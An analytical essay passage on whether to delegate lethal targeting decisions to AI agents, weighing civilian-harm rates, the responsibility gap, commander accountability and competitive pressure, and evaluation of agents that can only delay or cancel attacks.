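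If an agent really did harm fewer civilians than human crews, refusing to use it would lead to avoidable harm. Suppose human crews harm civilians in 5 of every 1,000 engagements and an agent does so in 1. Keeping the human crews would then mean four more cases of harm per 1,000 engagements. A supporter of the agent can fairly ask critics to explain to the people harmed why keeping the decision with humans was worth it.

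Critics who accept the supporter's standard can still object that the lower rate may hold only in the simulator. They can also object that if the agent makes attacking cheaper and safer for its own side, commanders may attack more often. With ten times as many engagements, the agent would cause 10 cases of harm instead of the human crews' 5, even though its rate of harm per engagement is one-fifth of theirs. A test that measures only harm per engagement would not detect this increase, so an evaluator should also ask how often the force expects to use the system.

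Others object to delegating the decision to kill at all. Drinkall notes that the debate includes human dignity and the "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody clearly answers for a decision shared by people and software. On this view, the decision to kill someone requires a person who can understand what that death means and be held to account for it. No number of harmless runs can answer this objection, because a lower error rate does not meet that requirement.

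Supporters reply that a commander who sends an agent into a district remains responsible, as with any other weapon. This is convincing when the commander could foresee roughly what the agent would do, but less so when the agent picks a person the commander had never considered, for reasons nobody can reconstruct. The operators in Zaporizhzhia chose the petrol station and can answer for that choice, but if an agent had a whole district to search, much more of the decision would depend on its policy. Good testing can reduce this problem by making the agent's behaviour more foreseeable, but it doesn't meet the objection that a machine should never choose a target, however predictably it does so.

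Some military planners favor delegation for a different reason, which is competition with rivals. The revised US targeting doctrine argues that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require" completely autonomous systems. This argument would apply even if the systems harmed more civilians than people do, so an evaluator should not accept it as evidence of restraint.

Companies that build advanced AI have an interest in the outcome, but they don't all claim that their systems are ready. In November 2026, responding to the Vals report, in which Anthropic's models did worst, an Anthropic spokesperson said that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. The spokesperson also said that Vals had tested image recognition, not competence in real operations. The company's statement is about reliability, so better test results could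 in principle change it, unlike the objection to delegation. It applies more directly to general-purpose models than to a small policy trained for one vehicle, but the developer of such a policy would still have to show that it performs better.

The two sides have less to dispute over an agent that can only delay or cancel an attack. People would still make every decision to fire. If the agent mistakenly detected a family in an empty house, the mission would suffer, and an evaluator would have to check whether the delay endangered anyone else. If it missed a family, the crew would be no worse off than without it, provided they kept looking for civilians themselves. That condition needs testing with real crews, because people who rely on a warning system may stop checking.
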